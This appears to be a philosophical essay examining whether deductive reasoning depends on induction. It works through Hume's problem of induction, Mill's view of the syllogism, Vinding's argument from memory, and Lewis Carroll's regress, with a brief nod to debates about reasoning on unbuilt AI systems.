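# Does Deductive Reasoning Rest on Induction? The Regress of Justifying Logic and Its Bearing on Arguments About Advanced AI

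## What deduction and induction are, and four ways one might rest on the other

Deductive reasoning, of which mathematical proof is the standard example, is usually considered certain because true premises and correct steps guarantee a true conclusion. Inductive reasoning, which goes from what people have observed to what they have not, is considered less certain, since seeing a thousand white swans does not rule out a black one. Some philosophers and forum writers think this contrast is misleading because deduction itself depends on induction. In their view, anyone who works through a proof assumes that logic, memory and the general order of the world will continue as before, and the only ground for this assumption is that they have done so until now. The claim has no single recognised author, but Magnus Vinding's *Induction Is All We Got* (2016), one of its plainest statements, argues that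 all reasoning is ultimately inductive.

The question comes up in disputes about advanced AI. Some of the arguments concern systems that nobody has built, so nobody can observe them, and people disagree about how far reasoning can substitute for observation. If all reasoning ultimately rested on observation, that might count against such arguments, depending largely on what "rests on" means.

### The terms

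The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* illustrates deduction with the most familiar example there is:

- All men are mortal.
- Socrates is a man.
- Therefore, Socrates is mortal.

An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument "all men are fish; Socrates is a man; so Socrates is a fish" is valid but not sound, because its first premise is false. Deduction is reasoning that its author means to be valid.

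Induction goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, and the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, everyone on record as born before 1850 has died, so the people alive today will die too. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Tim and Harry have had a row that ended their friendship, and someone then sees them jogging together. The best explanation is that they have made up.

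New information can undermine an inductive or abductive argument without showing that any of its premises was false. If we learn that Tim and Harry are former business partners who still have money to sort out, the jogging is no longer much evidence that they are friends. New information cannot undermine a valid argument in this way. The conclusion about Socrates still follows whatever premises we add to the original two.

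Mathematical induction, despite the name, is a form of deduction. To prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², one checks that this holds for *n* = 1 and then shows that if it holds for one number *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1, because *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)². These two facts guarantee the result for every whole number from 1 up. Induction in the sense relevant here would mean noticing that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 come to 1, 4 and 9, and guessing that the pattern continues.

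The distinction between deductive and inductive arguments is less settled than textbooks suggest. If it depends on the arguer's intention, then "Dom Pérignon is a champagne; so, it is made in France" is deductive for someone who thinks that champagne comes only from France by definition, and inductive for someone who uses the word for any fizzy wine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article recommends that philosophers drop the classification and ask instead how well the premises support the conclusion. Dropping it would not affect the present question, because once the meanings of the words are fixed, whether the premises guarantee the conclusion does not depend on anyone's intentions.

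Vinding uses "induction" for whatever seems right in light of a person's fallible experience so far. With a definition that broad, "deduction rests on induction" comes close to "people believe what seems right to them", which few would deny. The claim is only interesting if induction keeps its ordinary, narrower sense.

### Hume's problem of induction

*Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of a book the Scottish philosopher David Hume published in 1748, is the classic statement of the problem of induction. Hume divided the objects of human reasoning into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Pythagoras's theorem is a relation of ideas. Thought alone can establish it, and it would be true even if nature contained no triangles. The opposite of a matter of fact is always conceivable. For example, we can suppose without contradiction that the sun will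 not rise tomorrow, though it would greatly surprise us if it didn't.

Bread has nourished people so far, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. That inference depends on something like the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Leah Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle in *The Problem of Induction*. Hume asked what argument could support that assumption, and he thought there were only two candidates.

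One way to defend the principle that nature is uniform is a demonstrative argument, which would have to show that denying the principle is contradictory. Denying it isn't contradictory, because anyone can imagine trees that flourish in December and wither in June. The other is an argument from experience, which infers that nature will go on being uniform because it has been uniform up to now. That inference assumes the principle it is meant to support, so the argument is circular.

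People often shorten this to "a deductive defence is unavailable and an inductive one is circular", which is fine for most purposes. Henderson warns, though, that "demonstrative" does not simply mean "deductive". One can validly deduce that tomorrow will resemble yesterday from the premise that nature is the same at all times; the trouble is that nobody has a right to the premise. The version that Franz Huber gives in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* handles this by allowing only premises that state information we already have. No valid argument from those can answer a question that our information leaves open. (As he remarks, an omniscient being would have no problem of induction.)

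Hume thought that habit, not argument, produces our expectation that bread will nourish us, and he did not advise anyone to give that expectation up. His evidence was that people trust eggs to taste alike only after eating a good many of them, whereas if reasoning produced the expectation, one case should be as good as a hundred. By contrast, going through the Socrates syllogism a hundred times does not make it any more valid, although an inductivist (someone who holds that deduction itself rests on induction) will say that it makes us more confident in it.

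Vinding (2018), in *The (Non-)Problem of Induction*, thinks Hume's worry mostly dissolves once we compare hypotheses by their probability. If nature were uniform only where people have looked, the observed part of the world would be extraordinarily special, and it is more plausible that the observed part is not special. This is a sensible way to weigh hypotheses, but I doubt Hume would accept it as an answer, because he could ask again what entitles anyone to treat the observed part as a guide to what is probable elsewhere.

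### The trilemma about justification

The circle in Hume's argument is a special case of a much older problem, which Sextus Empiricus set out in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* in the second or third century CE. Sextus was a Pyrrhonian sceptic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), this meant being skilled at matching every argument with an equally strong opposing one, which leads to suspending judgement. A sceptic can ask for a proof of any claim, and then for a proof of that proof. The chain of proofs must either go on for ever, return to something it was supposed to establish, or stop at an unproved assumption. Philosophers now call this Agrippa's trilemma or the Münchhausen trilemma.

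Sextus raised two objections to stopping at an unproved assumption, which may seem the least bad option. If one side may assume something without proof, the other side may assume the opposite. And if an unproved assumption is good enough, one could assume the conclusion itself instead of arguing for it.

The question "Why trust logic?" raises this problem directly. Modus ponens, for example, is the rule that lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A natural defence is that if modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood, we may rely on it; it never does; so we may rely on it. But this defence itself uses modus ponens. Defending the rule by another rule only moves the question to that other rule, and declaring that it needs no defence simply assumes it. Appealing to its good record raises Hume's problem of induction. As Bickenbach points out in *Justifying Deduction*, such a record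 could at best show that valid arguments usually preserve truth, not that they always do. Haack argued in *The Justification of Deduction* (1976) that deduction faces problems analogous to those of induction.

None of this yet favours the inductivist, because the trilemma applies to every belief, including beliefs about experience. Vinding stops the chain of justification at conscious impressions, such as the impression that two plus two is four. He compares this to measuring a physical constant, which we neither derive from anything deeper nor merely assume. Asked what justifies induction, he answers "Nothing." Someone who stops at logic instead makes the same sort of move, and the trilemma gives no reason to prefer one stopping place to the other. The inductivist needs a further argument to show that deduction rests on induction, and not just that both rest on something unproved.

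### Four readings of the claim

People who make the claim have meant at least four different things by it, and Vinding's 2016 essay alone has passages that fit three of them. Applied to Socrates, they come out as follows:

- The premise reading: people learned by induction that all men are mortal.
- The performance reading: people trust that they have gone through the three lines correctly because minds and memories have a good track record at this sort of thing.
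- The law reading: experience supports the pattern itself, "all As are Bs; x is an A; so x is a B".
- The continuity reading: whoever uses the pattern assumes that it will go on holding in new cases.

Gauthier, in *Deduction Seems Vulnerable to the Problem of Induction*, gives the premise reading in its simplest form. We believe that all men are mortal because we have seen many people grow old and die, so the syllogism depends on induction, and he concludes that deduction has a justification problem too. The observation is correct, and John Stuart Mill built an account of the syllogism around it. But the problem is with justifying the premise. If we found an immortal man, the argument would be unsound but still valid. We can also see without studying death rates that *if* all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical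 Consequence* makes the general point by contrast with chemistry: discovering that water is H₂O took a lot of empirical work, but discovering that an argument is valid does not seem to require such work. Both sides can therefore accept the premise reading. They disagree about whether deduction needs support from experience even when the premises are given, which is the question the performance, law and continuity readings address.

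The performance reading is about reasoners. DRMacIver's *The problem of deduction* borrows a distinction from Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni's book *Reliable Reasoning* between deduction, which is an account of what follows from what, and inference, which is something people do. Suppose someone believes that all swans are white, that this bird is a swan, and that this bird is black. By the usual rules of logic, anything follows from those beliefs, including that cabbage makes people immortal. Nobody infers that; they give up one of the three beliefs instead, and logic does not determine which one.

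People can make mistakes when they draw inferences. Mistakes are unlikely in a three-line argument about Socrates, though even there a reader has to remember the first line on reaching the last. They are much more likely in a long proof. Vinding points out that most mathematicians who accept Fermat's Last Theorem have not mastered the proof and are trusting colleagues who have. He also mentions that mathematicians widely accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map until 1890, when the proof turned out to be wrong. In his view, someone who has done all the steps alone is also trusting a fallible mind and memory.

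So far this seems right, and it doesn't affect validity, since Kempe's proof was as faulty in 1880 as in 1890. But Vinding goes further. He argues that deductive knowledge rests on the reliability of memory, that trusting memory is the core of induction, and hence that deductive knowledge rests on induction. The claim about memory is the weak point, because to infer from memory's track record that memory is reliable, one would have to remember the track record. Vinding himself describes trust in memory as an assumption that nobody can avoid, which suggests that induction and deduction both need it, not that it results from induction.

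The law reading is the most ambitious, because it would make logic something like a very well confirmed physical theory. Vinding describes deductions as "experiments that we run in our heads", which come out the same way every time, so we conclude that they will keep doing so. Hume, by contrast, took Euclid's theorems to be certain whatever nature contains. Defenders of the law reading need to explain what would count as a failed experiment. If Socrates appeared to be immortal, people would decide that not all men are mortal, or that he was not a man, rather than that the pattern of inference had failed. If people always reject a premise instead of the inference, a perfect record does little to test the logic. An inductivist can reply that people protect any deeply entrenched theory in this way, and that enough problems elsewhere might still lead them to revise the logic.

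On continuity, Vinding argues that logical deductions are part of the world, so assuming they will be valid at all times and places means assuming that the world is uniform. People find this same assumption troubling in induction. His 2018 essay adds that nobody can question uniformity without assuming that there will be a next moment and that words will still mean the same thing in it.

The point about words is true, but it proves less than it seems to. If "mortal" changed its meaning between the first line of the syllogism and the last, the sentences would no longer express a valid argument, but the argument the speaker meant to give would still be valid. People know from experience that words keep their meanings, which is an ordinary fact about the world. It is much less clear that there is a similar fact about logic continuing to hold. For the syllogism to stop working next Thursday,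 there would have to be a Thursday on which all men are mortal, Socrates is a man and Socrates is not mortal, and it is hard to see what that could mean. Vinding agrees that it seems to make no sense, but he takes this to be a fact about what human minds can make sense of, and human minds can be wrong.

Even if he is right about that, assuming something is different from inferring it. Someone who draws a conclusion about Socrates today may assume that the same pattern will work tomorrow without having inferred this from its past successes, and today's conclusion does not obviously need that assumption. To get from a shared assumption of uniformity to the claim that deduction rests on induction, the inductivist has to show that deduction requires the assumption and that only past experience could support it.

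## The view that all deduction is induction

The most thorough attempt to show that deduction depends on experience is John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843). Mill started from the old complaint that syllogisms beg the question. His example used the Duke of Wellington, who was then still alive: all men are mortal, the Duke is a man, and so the Duke is mortal.

According to the complaint, nobody can justifiably assert the first premise, "all men are mortal", without already being sure that every man will die, including the Duke. Anyone who doubts that the Duke will die should also doubt the premise, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Mill thought that nobody could answer this complaint, but he also thought that people obviously learn things by such reasoning, since everybody knew that the Duke would die before anyone had observed his death.

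Archbishop Whately, who wrote a standard logic textbook of the time, held that reasoning only unfolds what the premises already contain, so someone who accepts the premises has accepted the conclusion without noticing. Mill didn't find this much help, because it doesn't explain how a few definitions and axioms can contain the whole of geometry. It also raises the question of whether anyone should have asserted "all men are mortal" before checking what it covered.

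### From particulars to particulars

Mill's own solution was that people infer the Duke's mortality from the deaths of John, Thomas and everyone else who has died, not from the general premise. Those deaths are all the evidence there is. If they are enough to support the claim that all men are mortal, they are enough to support the claim about the Duke directly, and the general premise adds no further evidence. Mill concluded that "all inference is from particulars to particulars."

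On this account, the general premise is a memorandum of what people have observed and what they have decided they may infer from it. The induction is finished once someone has written the memorandum, and applying it to the Duke only requires reading it correctly. Mill compared the usual view to thinking that a man knows a fact because it is in his notebook, when he must have learned it before he wrote it down.

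He gave examples of people who manage without the memorandum. A child who has burnt a finger avoids the next candle without ever having thought "fire burns", and so does a dog. A Scottish manufacturer hired an English dyer, famous for his colours, to teach the other workmen. The dyer measured his ingredients by the handful, and when the manufacturer asked him to convert the handfuls into weights, he couldn't, because he had learned from individual cases and had never turned them into a rule.

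Mill still thought syllogisms useful as a check on inferences. Suppose a Roman who had lived under several good emperors expected the next one, Commodus, to be just too. This might sound reasonable as a prediction about one man. But if his evidence supports that prediction, it should equally support "all Roman emperors are just", and considering that general claim would have reminded him of unjust emperors such as Nero and Domitian.

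This is hard to fault as an account of the evidence about the Duke, but less convincing as an account of all general premises. Godden (2017), in *Mill on logic*, endorses a counterexample from Geoffrey Scarre: all UK citizens over 18 can vote in parliamentary elections; Jim is a UK citizen over 18; so Jim can vote. People learn the general premise by reading the statute, not by watching citizens vote, so here the general claim comes first.

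Mill had considered cases like this, where a general statement comes from a legislator or a trusted authority. He said that working out whether the statement covers a particular person is interpretation, not inference. That is consistent, but it means that "all inference is induction" is true partly because he refuses to call anything else inference. Someone who works out from a statute that Jim can vote has still learned something by deduction, even if Mill calls it interpretation.

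### Are the laws of logic generalisations too?

So far, Mill's theory is a version of the premise reading, on which induction supplies the premises of a deduction. But he also applied it to logic itself. He thought every affirmative syllogism about matters of fact relies on the axiom that things which coexist with the same thing coexist with one another. For example, mortality goes with being a man, and being a man goes with being the Duke, so mortality goes with being the Duke. Mill took the axiom to be a fact about the world, and Godden stresses that for Mill such axioms needed inductive support like any other general truth.

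In a chapter he added to later editions, Mill extended this to the law of contradiction, which says that a proposition cannot be both true and false. He called it one of "our first and most familiar generalizations from experience". Some of this experience is introspective, because we find that belief and disbelief are states of mind that exclude each other. The rest comes from observing the outside world, where light and darkness, sound and silence, and motion and rest also exclude each other.

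He did not think this about every rule of logic, though. As John Skorupski explains in his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005), Mill distinguished real inferences from merely apparent ones, whose conclusions repeat something the premises literally assert. The inference from "A and B" to "A" is merely apparent, so it needs no justification. Mill therefore held that some of logic is empty of content and the rest is a very well confirmed theory about the world.

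The German logician Gottlob Frege objected that accounts like this one confuse laws of truth with laws about what people take to be true. Something can be true even if everybody takes it to be false. If the law of contradiction described how belief and disbelief behave, a person who believed and disbelieved the same thing would be a counterexample to it, as a black swan is to "All swans are white." But when we meet such a person, we conclude that the person is confused and keep the law.

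Mill has a reply, which Godden explains. Mill wanted logic to guide people's thinking rather than describe it, and he called logic a science of proof or evidence, not of belief. He could therefore agree with Frege that a law of logic is about truth, and add that people discover such laws through experience. This combination may explain his odd place in the history of psychologism, the view that logic belongs to psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his book inspired many of the view's German supporters but also contained important ideas against it.

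On balance, I think Frege's objection defeats only the introspective half of Mill's evidence. The other half has a different problem, because an observer who records that darkness is absent wherever light is present must already treat "absent" and "present" as excluding each other. A survey of arguments against psychologism in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a similar one, that psychology cannot be the foundation of logic because it presupposes logic. Mill could answer that experience trains children to respect the law long before they can state it, as it trains them to avoid candles. That may well be how people come to believe the law, but it doesn't show that their experience is evidence for it.

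### The argument from memory

Vinding bases his argument on memory rather than on a theory of the syllogism. People keep all their beliefs in memory, including those about logic, and when they rely on memory they assume that information stored earlier still applies. He considers this extension of old information to a new moment the core of induction, so he concludes that anyone who relies on a deduction relies on induction.

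Vinding thinks nobody can avoid trusting memory, because people discover that their memory has misled them only by trusting other memories, and even someone who doubts everything has to trust that he is doubting. He infers that trust in memory deserves at least as much certainty as any conclusion of logic. On his theory, deduction seems more certain than induction because, as far as people can tell, their deductions never give a different result when repeated, whereas predictions about swans sometimes fail.

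The problem is with the words "still applies". Someone who remembers that the bus leaves at nine could be wrong in two ways, because they may misremember the time or the company may have changed the timetable since. Someone who remembers Pythagoras's theorem may also misremember it, but apparently doesn't run the second risk, since nobody has to check whether the theorem has changed overnight. Trusting an old timetable is inductive because it assumes that the timetable hasn't changed, and trusting an old theorem doesn't seem to need that kind of assumption unless truths of logic and mathematics can change.

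Critics can also charge Vinding with confusing how people hold a belief with what makes an inference valid. Astronomers know about many moons only through telescopes, but the moons don't depend on telescopes. Similarly, a person may need memory to follow a proof without the proof's validity depending on anyone's memory.

Vinding could reply that his conclusion is about deductive *knowledge*, and that he never claimed memory makes inferences valid. On that reading, he doesn't slide from one claim to the other. But he also denies that logic is anything apart from the physical world, and his argument for this is weaker. He says that minds are physical and that mathematical truths are found in and by minds, so those truths are found in the physical world. The same reasoning would imply that the Sun is in people's heads whenever they think about it.

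Even as a claim about knowledge, the argument conflicts with a point Mill himself made. He inferred that a friend was walking towards him because he saw the friend, not because he recognised that his eyes were open and that eyesight is a means of knowledge. His eyes had to work, but "my eyes work" wasn't one of his premises. Similarly, a person's memory has to work for them to follow the argument about the Duke, but it doesn't follow that the argument has a further premise about memory, which induction would have to support.

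Doubting the rules of deduction has different practical consequences from doubting the minds that apply them. Herbert Spencer thought that every additional step makes an argument less certain, because each step relies again on the same fallible test. Mill replied that if an argument uses one axiom a hundred times, there is still only one chance that the axiom is wrong. He is right about axioms, but memory and attention can fail at step 40 after working for the first 39. Vinding's observations about fallible minds are a good reason to be more careful with long proofs than with short ones, but they give no similar reason to doubt the rules that the proofs use.

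### The ladder of abstraction

Put together, Mill's and Vinding's accounts suggest a ladder of claims, each more general than the one before. An inductivist holds that experience supports all of them:

1. This man: the Duke will die, as John and Thomas did.
2. All men: every human being dies.
3. Organisms in general: living bodies wear out, or something kills them.
4. The rule that takes "all" to "this one": whatever is true of every member of a group is true of each member.
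5. The expectation that rules like this will keep working.

The view is attractive because there seems to be no good place to stop justifying claims by induction. We naturally justify a specific claim by showing that it fits a more general pattern, and we justify the pattern by the many cases in which it has held. Mill extended this reasoning to the principle that nature is uniform, which he thought people arrived at only after discovering many particular laws. The rules of logic have held in every case anyone has examined, on every subject, so an inductivist can see them as the best-confirmed generalisations of all.

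According to Godden, Mill supports the whole ladder with a natural history of induction and offers no further justification. People generalise spontaneously, this works often enough to get science started, and science then improves on it. Mill thought that if this rough kind of induction were worthless, anything built on it would be worthless too, just as nobody could rely on telescopes if eyes were untrustworthy. He answered the objection that past experience can't inform us about the future with a point borrowed from Joseph Priestley, that we have had abundant experience of what *was* future. Hume would have replied that this answer repeats the same circular reasoning.

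The fourth claim differs from the first three because people use it whenever they apply a general claim to a case. They need it to get from "all men" to the Duke, or from "all organisms" to "all men". Skorupski shows how awkward this is for Mill by asking whether the inference from "everything is F" to "*a* is F" is real or merely apparent in Mill's sense.

Suppose the step from "all" to "this one" is a real inference. Then by Mill's principles it needs support from experience. But applying a general finding that such inferences work to the inference at hand would require another step from "all" to "this one". (Lewis Carroll built a famous regress out of a similar difficulty.) Going directly from past instances to the new one, as Mill prefers, doesn't help much either. In a past instance, everything in some box would have been red, and so would the ball that someone then took out. But anyone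 who had checked everything in the box had already checked that ball, so taking it out didn't test the inference.

Skorupski sees two ways for Mill to make the inference merely apparent:

- "Everything is F" could be a long conjunction, "*a* is F and *b* is F and so on", in which case "*a* is F" just repeats part of it. The drawback is that nobody can list all men, least of all those who haven't been born yet.
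- "Everything is F" might not state a fact at all. It might express a commitment to conclude "F" about anything that comes along. This fits Mill's talk of memoranda, and his comparison of a reasoner to a judge who applies a law.

According to Skorupski, Mill comes close to both ideas but states neither clearly. Under either idea, the step from "all men" to the Duke isn't an induction, so Mill would have to remove the fourth claim from the ladder. He could still ask why people should honour their commitments. His answer was that consistency requires it, because it would be contradictory to assert something about all men and then refuse to assert it about one of them. That answer relies on the law of contradiction, which brings back the question of whether people know that law from experience.

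### Deduction as a limiting case of probability

Another argument for the inductivist's conclusion comes from probability theory. The blog post *Deduction is a special case of induction* starts with an instance of modus ponens: if it is raining, the ground is wet; it is raining; so the ground is wet. It then replaces certainty with numbers. Suppose that the chance of rain is 60%, that the ground is wet 98% of the time when it rains, and that it is wet 10% of the time when it doesn't. The chance that the ground is wet is then

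0.98 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.628.

If we raise the 98% to 100% and observe rain, the chance of wet ground is also 100%, and the inference is modus ponens again.

Modus tollens, the rule that from "if A then B" and "not B" one may infer "not A", works in the opposite direction, from dry ground to no rain. It therefore needs Bayes's theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of new evidence. With a vertical bar for "given", the theorem in this case is

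P(rain | dry) = P(dry | rain) × P(rain) / P(dry).

With the original numbers, P(dry | rain) is 0.02 and P(dry) is 1 − 0.628 = 0.372. P(rain | dry) is therefore 0.02 × 0.6 / 0.372, or about 0.03, so dry ground makes rain very unlikely but doesn't rule it out. If rain *always* wets the ground, P(dry | rain) is 0 and so is P(rain | dry), and we can conclude that it isn't raining, which is the same inference as modus tollens.

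The method also gives the right result for a well-known fallacy, inferring rain from wet ground. The probability of rain given wet ground is 0.936 with the original numbers, and only about 0.94 even if rain always wets the ground, because something else may have wetted it. The probability reaches 1 only if we assume that nothing but rain ever wets the ground. *Deduction is a special case of induction* concludes that there is only one kind of reasoning, and that people call it deduction when the probabilities reach 1.

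The calculations are correct, but they don't show which of the two depends on the other. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, a leading advocate of Bayesian methods, described the relation the other way round. As *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* reports, he regarded probability theory as an extension of propositional logic to degrees of certainty, which suggests that the logic comes first. (A circle is a limiting case of an ellipse, too, and nobody infers that circles rest on ellipses.)

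A more serious objection is that the axioms of probability presuppose logic. Subtracting 0.628 from 1 to get the chance of dry ground assumes that the ground is either wet or not wet, and never both. Adding up the cases with and without rain assumes that they exclude each other. Proving Bayes's theorem also takes deduction. Even where the evidence is uncertain, 0.628 follows from the three numbers we started with as strictly as "Socrates is mortal" follows from its premises. According to EBSCO's reference article on Frege, he had a similar objection to treating arithmetic as inductive, which was that induction presupposes probability theory, and probability theory presupposes arithmetic.

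An inductivist can reply that people don't learn things in the order a textbook presents them. Bertrand Russell made a similar point in a 1907 paper that Godden compares with Mill. Logicians derive 2 + 2 = 4 from axioms that are less obvious than 2 + 2 = 4, and in practice people accept the axioms because they lead to such results. Shepherds probably knew that two sheep and two sheep make four sheep thousands of years before anyone stated the general proposition. Similarly, people and animals weighed evidence long before anyone wrote down axioms for it.

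This reply has some force, but it abandons the argument from probability theory and returns to a claim about how people acquired their logic. The blog post also ends with such a claim, suggesting that evolution, social learning and repeated exposure to patterns that work have shaped people's sense of what is valid. That may be true, but Frege would say that it explains why people take certain inferences to be valid and leaves open whether they are.

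### Could logic stop holding tomorrow?

The last claim on the ladder, that the rules of logic will keep working, needs support from experience only if they could stop working. Vinding distinguishes doubting whether human minds track logic correctly from doubting whether logic itself is stable. He grants that the second kind of doubt seems to refute itself. Anyone who wonders whether logic will apply tomorrow assumes that it either will or won't, and that assumption already relies on logic.

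He still thinks a very small doubt is reasonable. Arguments that seemed airtight have turned out to be wrong, so this one might be too. Some cosmological theories allow the laws of physics to change, and in his view mathematics is not separate from physics. A sufficiently exotic drug might also make a contradiction seem to make sense, and it would then be hard to be certain that the drugged state of mind was the mistaken one.

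If logic seemed to stop holding, people would look for another explanation. If two pebbles and two pebbles came to five, they would look for the extra pebble or conclude that pebbles had begun to split. If a computer printed a proof of a contradiction, they would suspect the program or the axioms. A quart of water poured into a quart of popcorn doesn't fill two quarts, but this doesn't shake anyone's confidence in EBSCO's example, 1 + 1 = 2. If a person reported that contradictions had started to make sense, people would take the report as evidence about that person rather than about logic.

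All of these events can be described consistently, and people would need logic to describe them. Saying that there are five pebbles is informative only because it rules out there being exactly four. So it is doubtful that "logic stopped holding" describes any possible observation, and if it doesn't, past observations can't have been evidence against it.

A good reply in Mill's writings is that what people can conceive is a poor guide to what is possible. People once found it incredible that anyone lived on the other side of the Earth, since they would surely fall off. The followers of Descartes could not conceive of one body moving another without touching it. But Mill himself noticed that people could easily picture men standing upside down on the far side of the globe, even though they couldn't believe it. They understood what they were denying, so a traveller could go there and prove them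 wrong, whereas nobody has described what a traveller would find in a place where logic had failed.

None of this guarantees that people have identified the right logic. Mill thought that the law of excluded middle, which says that every proposition is either true or false, needed a qualification, because a meaningless sentence such as "Abracadabra is a second intention" is neither. Quine later argued that science as a whole might give people reason to revise their logic. But Mill's example would have been just as good a reason to qualify the law a thousand years earlier, and people who accept it conclude that the unqualified law was always wrong. Vinding's points about fallible arguments and strange states of mind are reasons to take such errors seriously. Only his point about physics suggests that a correct logic could stop being correct, and it will persuade only someone who already believes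 that mathematical truths are physical facts.

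## The view that logic is not an assumption

When inductivists say that everyone who deduces something assumes logic, they make logic sound like another premise, usually an unstated one. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and had taught mathematics at Oxford, published *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue about what happens when someone states that premise. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in their introduction to the dialogue that nobody responded to it in Carroll's lifetime, although logicians had replied at once to an earlier puzzle of his. Philosophers of logic now consider the dialogue a classic.

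### Carroll's regress

The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down one small step from the first proof in Euclid's geometry:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) These two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) These two sides of the triangle are equal to each other.

They agree that Z follows from A and B, and that a reader might still fail to accept Z in either of two ways. He might see that it follows but doubt A or B. Or he might accept A and B without accepting a further statement:

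- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise takes the part of the reader who doesn't accept C, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force the Tortoise to accept Z.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C. It agrees, provided that he writes C in his notebook with the others. He now expects it to accept Z, since Z follows from A, B and C. But "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true" is a new statement, and the Tortoise says it might accept the first three without having seen that this one is true. Achilles writes the new statement down as D. The Tortoise accepts D but still not Z. Achilles warns that logic will now force it to accept Z. The Tortoise answers that anything logic is good enough to tell it is worth writing down, so Achilles adds another statement, E. When the narrator passes by some months later, they have reached a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects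 several million more.

The Tortoise accepts every statement Achilles asks it to accept but never draws the conclusion. A longer list of statements can't change that, because somebody still has to infer Z from the list. Adding C doesn't repair the argument, since A and B already guarantee Z. Achilles goes wrong when he agrees that a reader who doesn't accept C is under no logical necessity to accept Z. From then on, he treats the step from A and B to Z as a missing premise.

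The usual lesson is that a rule of inference isn't a premise. A premise is something a person believes, whereas a rule is a way of getting from some beliefs to another, and people show that they have it by using it. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who wrote that learning to infer is "learning to do something". In formal logic, a system can prove a great deal with rules and no axioms, but without rules it can prove only its axioms. Believing a rule isn't enough to have it, and Saul Kripke later argued that nobody could adopt a basic rule just by accepting a statement of it.

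### What "assuming logic" can mean

Suppose someone reasons from "if it is raining, the ground is wet" and "it is raining" to "the ground is wet". An inductivist says this person assumes that modus ponens will hold in the new case, and that only its past record could support the assumption. If the assumption is a premise, it is a general version of Carroll's C and leads to the same regress.

Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning* (2003), an exchange between the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Timothy Williamson, contains a careful version of the argument. Boghossian directs it at people who think that we simply see that modus ponens is valid. Even if we do see this, to apply it to the rain we would have to reason that every inference of this form is valid, that this inference has this form, and that it is therefore valid. But that reasoning is itself an inference of the kind we were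 trying to justify. A thousand years of favourable experience would not help either, because we would also need an inference to apply that experience to the present case. So if people are entitled to use modus ponens, the entitlement can't come from knowing something about modus ponens.

Some philosophers go further, and *Logical Non-cognitivism* explores the idea that "modus ponens is valid" doesn't express knowledge in the ordinary sense. Avoiding Carroll's regress doesn't require going that far. Logicians can state that the rule is valid and argue about whether that is true, as long as ordinary reasoners don't have to settle the matter before they infer anything.

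People who reason deductively do assume logic in a weaker sense. Crispin Wright calls something a presupposition of an inquiry if doubting it in advance would commit a rational person to doubting the inquiry itself. Anyone who seriously doubted modus ponens would have to doubt the conclusions they had drawn with it, so people who use modus ponens presuppose it in this sense. But it doesn't follow that they need evidence for it. Similarly, when a wall looks red, we normally believe that it is red, and we would have reason to doubt that belief if we suspected that a red lamp was lighting a white wall. Philosophers disagree about whether we need a positive reason to think that the light is normal or just no reason to think that it isn't.

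Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, points out that intuitions about this change with the situation. A small child can know that a wall is red without having thought about lamps. But if an adult *claims* to know it and someone asks whether the light is normal, she can't reasonably answer that she has no view. Similarly, a mathematician who claims to have proved something has to say yes if someone asks whether she takes modus ponens to be valid. Carroll's argument doesn't refute this part of the inductivist's claim, but this part concerns only what she has to affirm when challenged. An inductivist would still have to show that her proof depended on evidence that modus ponens is valid.

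### Modus ponens and the meaning of "if"

Carroll's regress doesn't show that modus ponens is a good rule. Someone who regularly commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, inferring A from "if A then B" and B, is also applying a rule rather than assuming a premise. Some difference between the two rules must entitle people to use modus ponens and not the other.

An inference's validity alone doesn't entitle someone to make it. Boghossian imagines a person who goes straight from "*x*, *y*, *z* and *n* are positive whole numbers, and *n* is greater than 2" to "*xⁿ* + *yⁿ* is not equal to *zⁿ*". This inference never leads from truth to falsehood, because Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but someone who had never heard of the theorem wouldn't be entitled to make it. Yet if people must know that an inference is good before they make it, the Tortoise's regress returns. Boghossian concludes that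 some reasoning must be "blind but blameless", meaning that people are entitled to it without being able to say why.

His explanation is that using modus ponens is part of having the concept "if". Suppose a music lover believes that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall, and also believes that today is the 20th, but sees no connection between these beliefs and whether she is playing. The music lover apparently doesn't understand "if". We can't blame people for failing to check modus ponens before they used it, because they couldn't have had the thoughts they were supposed to check without using it.

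As it stands, this argument would also justify bad inferences, because people can build those into a concept too. The logician Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which lets us go from any statement A to "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" to B. We can then infer "the Moon is made of cheese" from "grass is green" in two steps. The old slur "boche" is a less artificial case. According to one account of its meaning, a person who has the concept will go from "he is German" to "he is boche", and from there to "he is cruel", but learning the word doesn't entitle anyone to think Germans are cruel.

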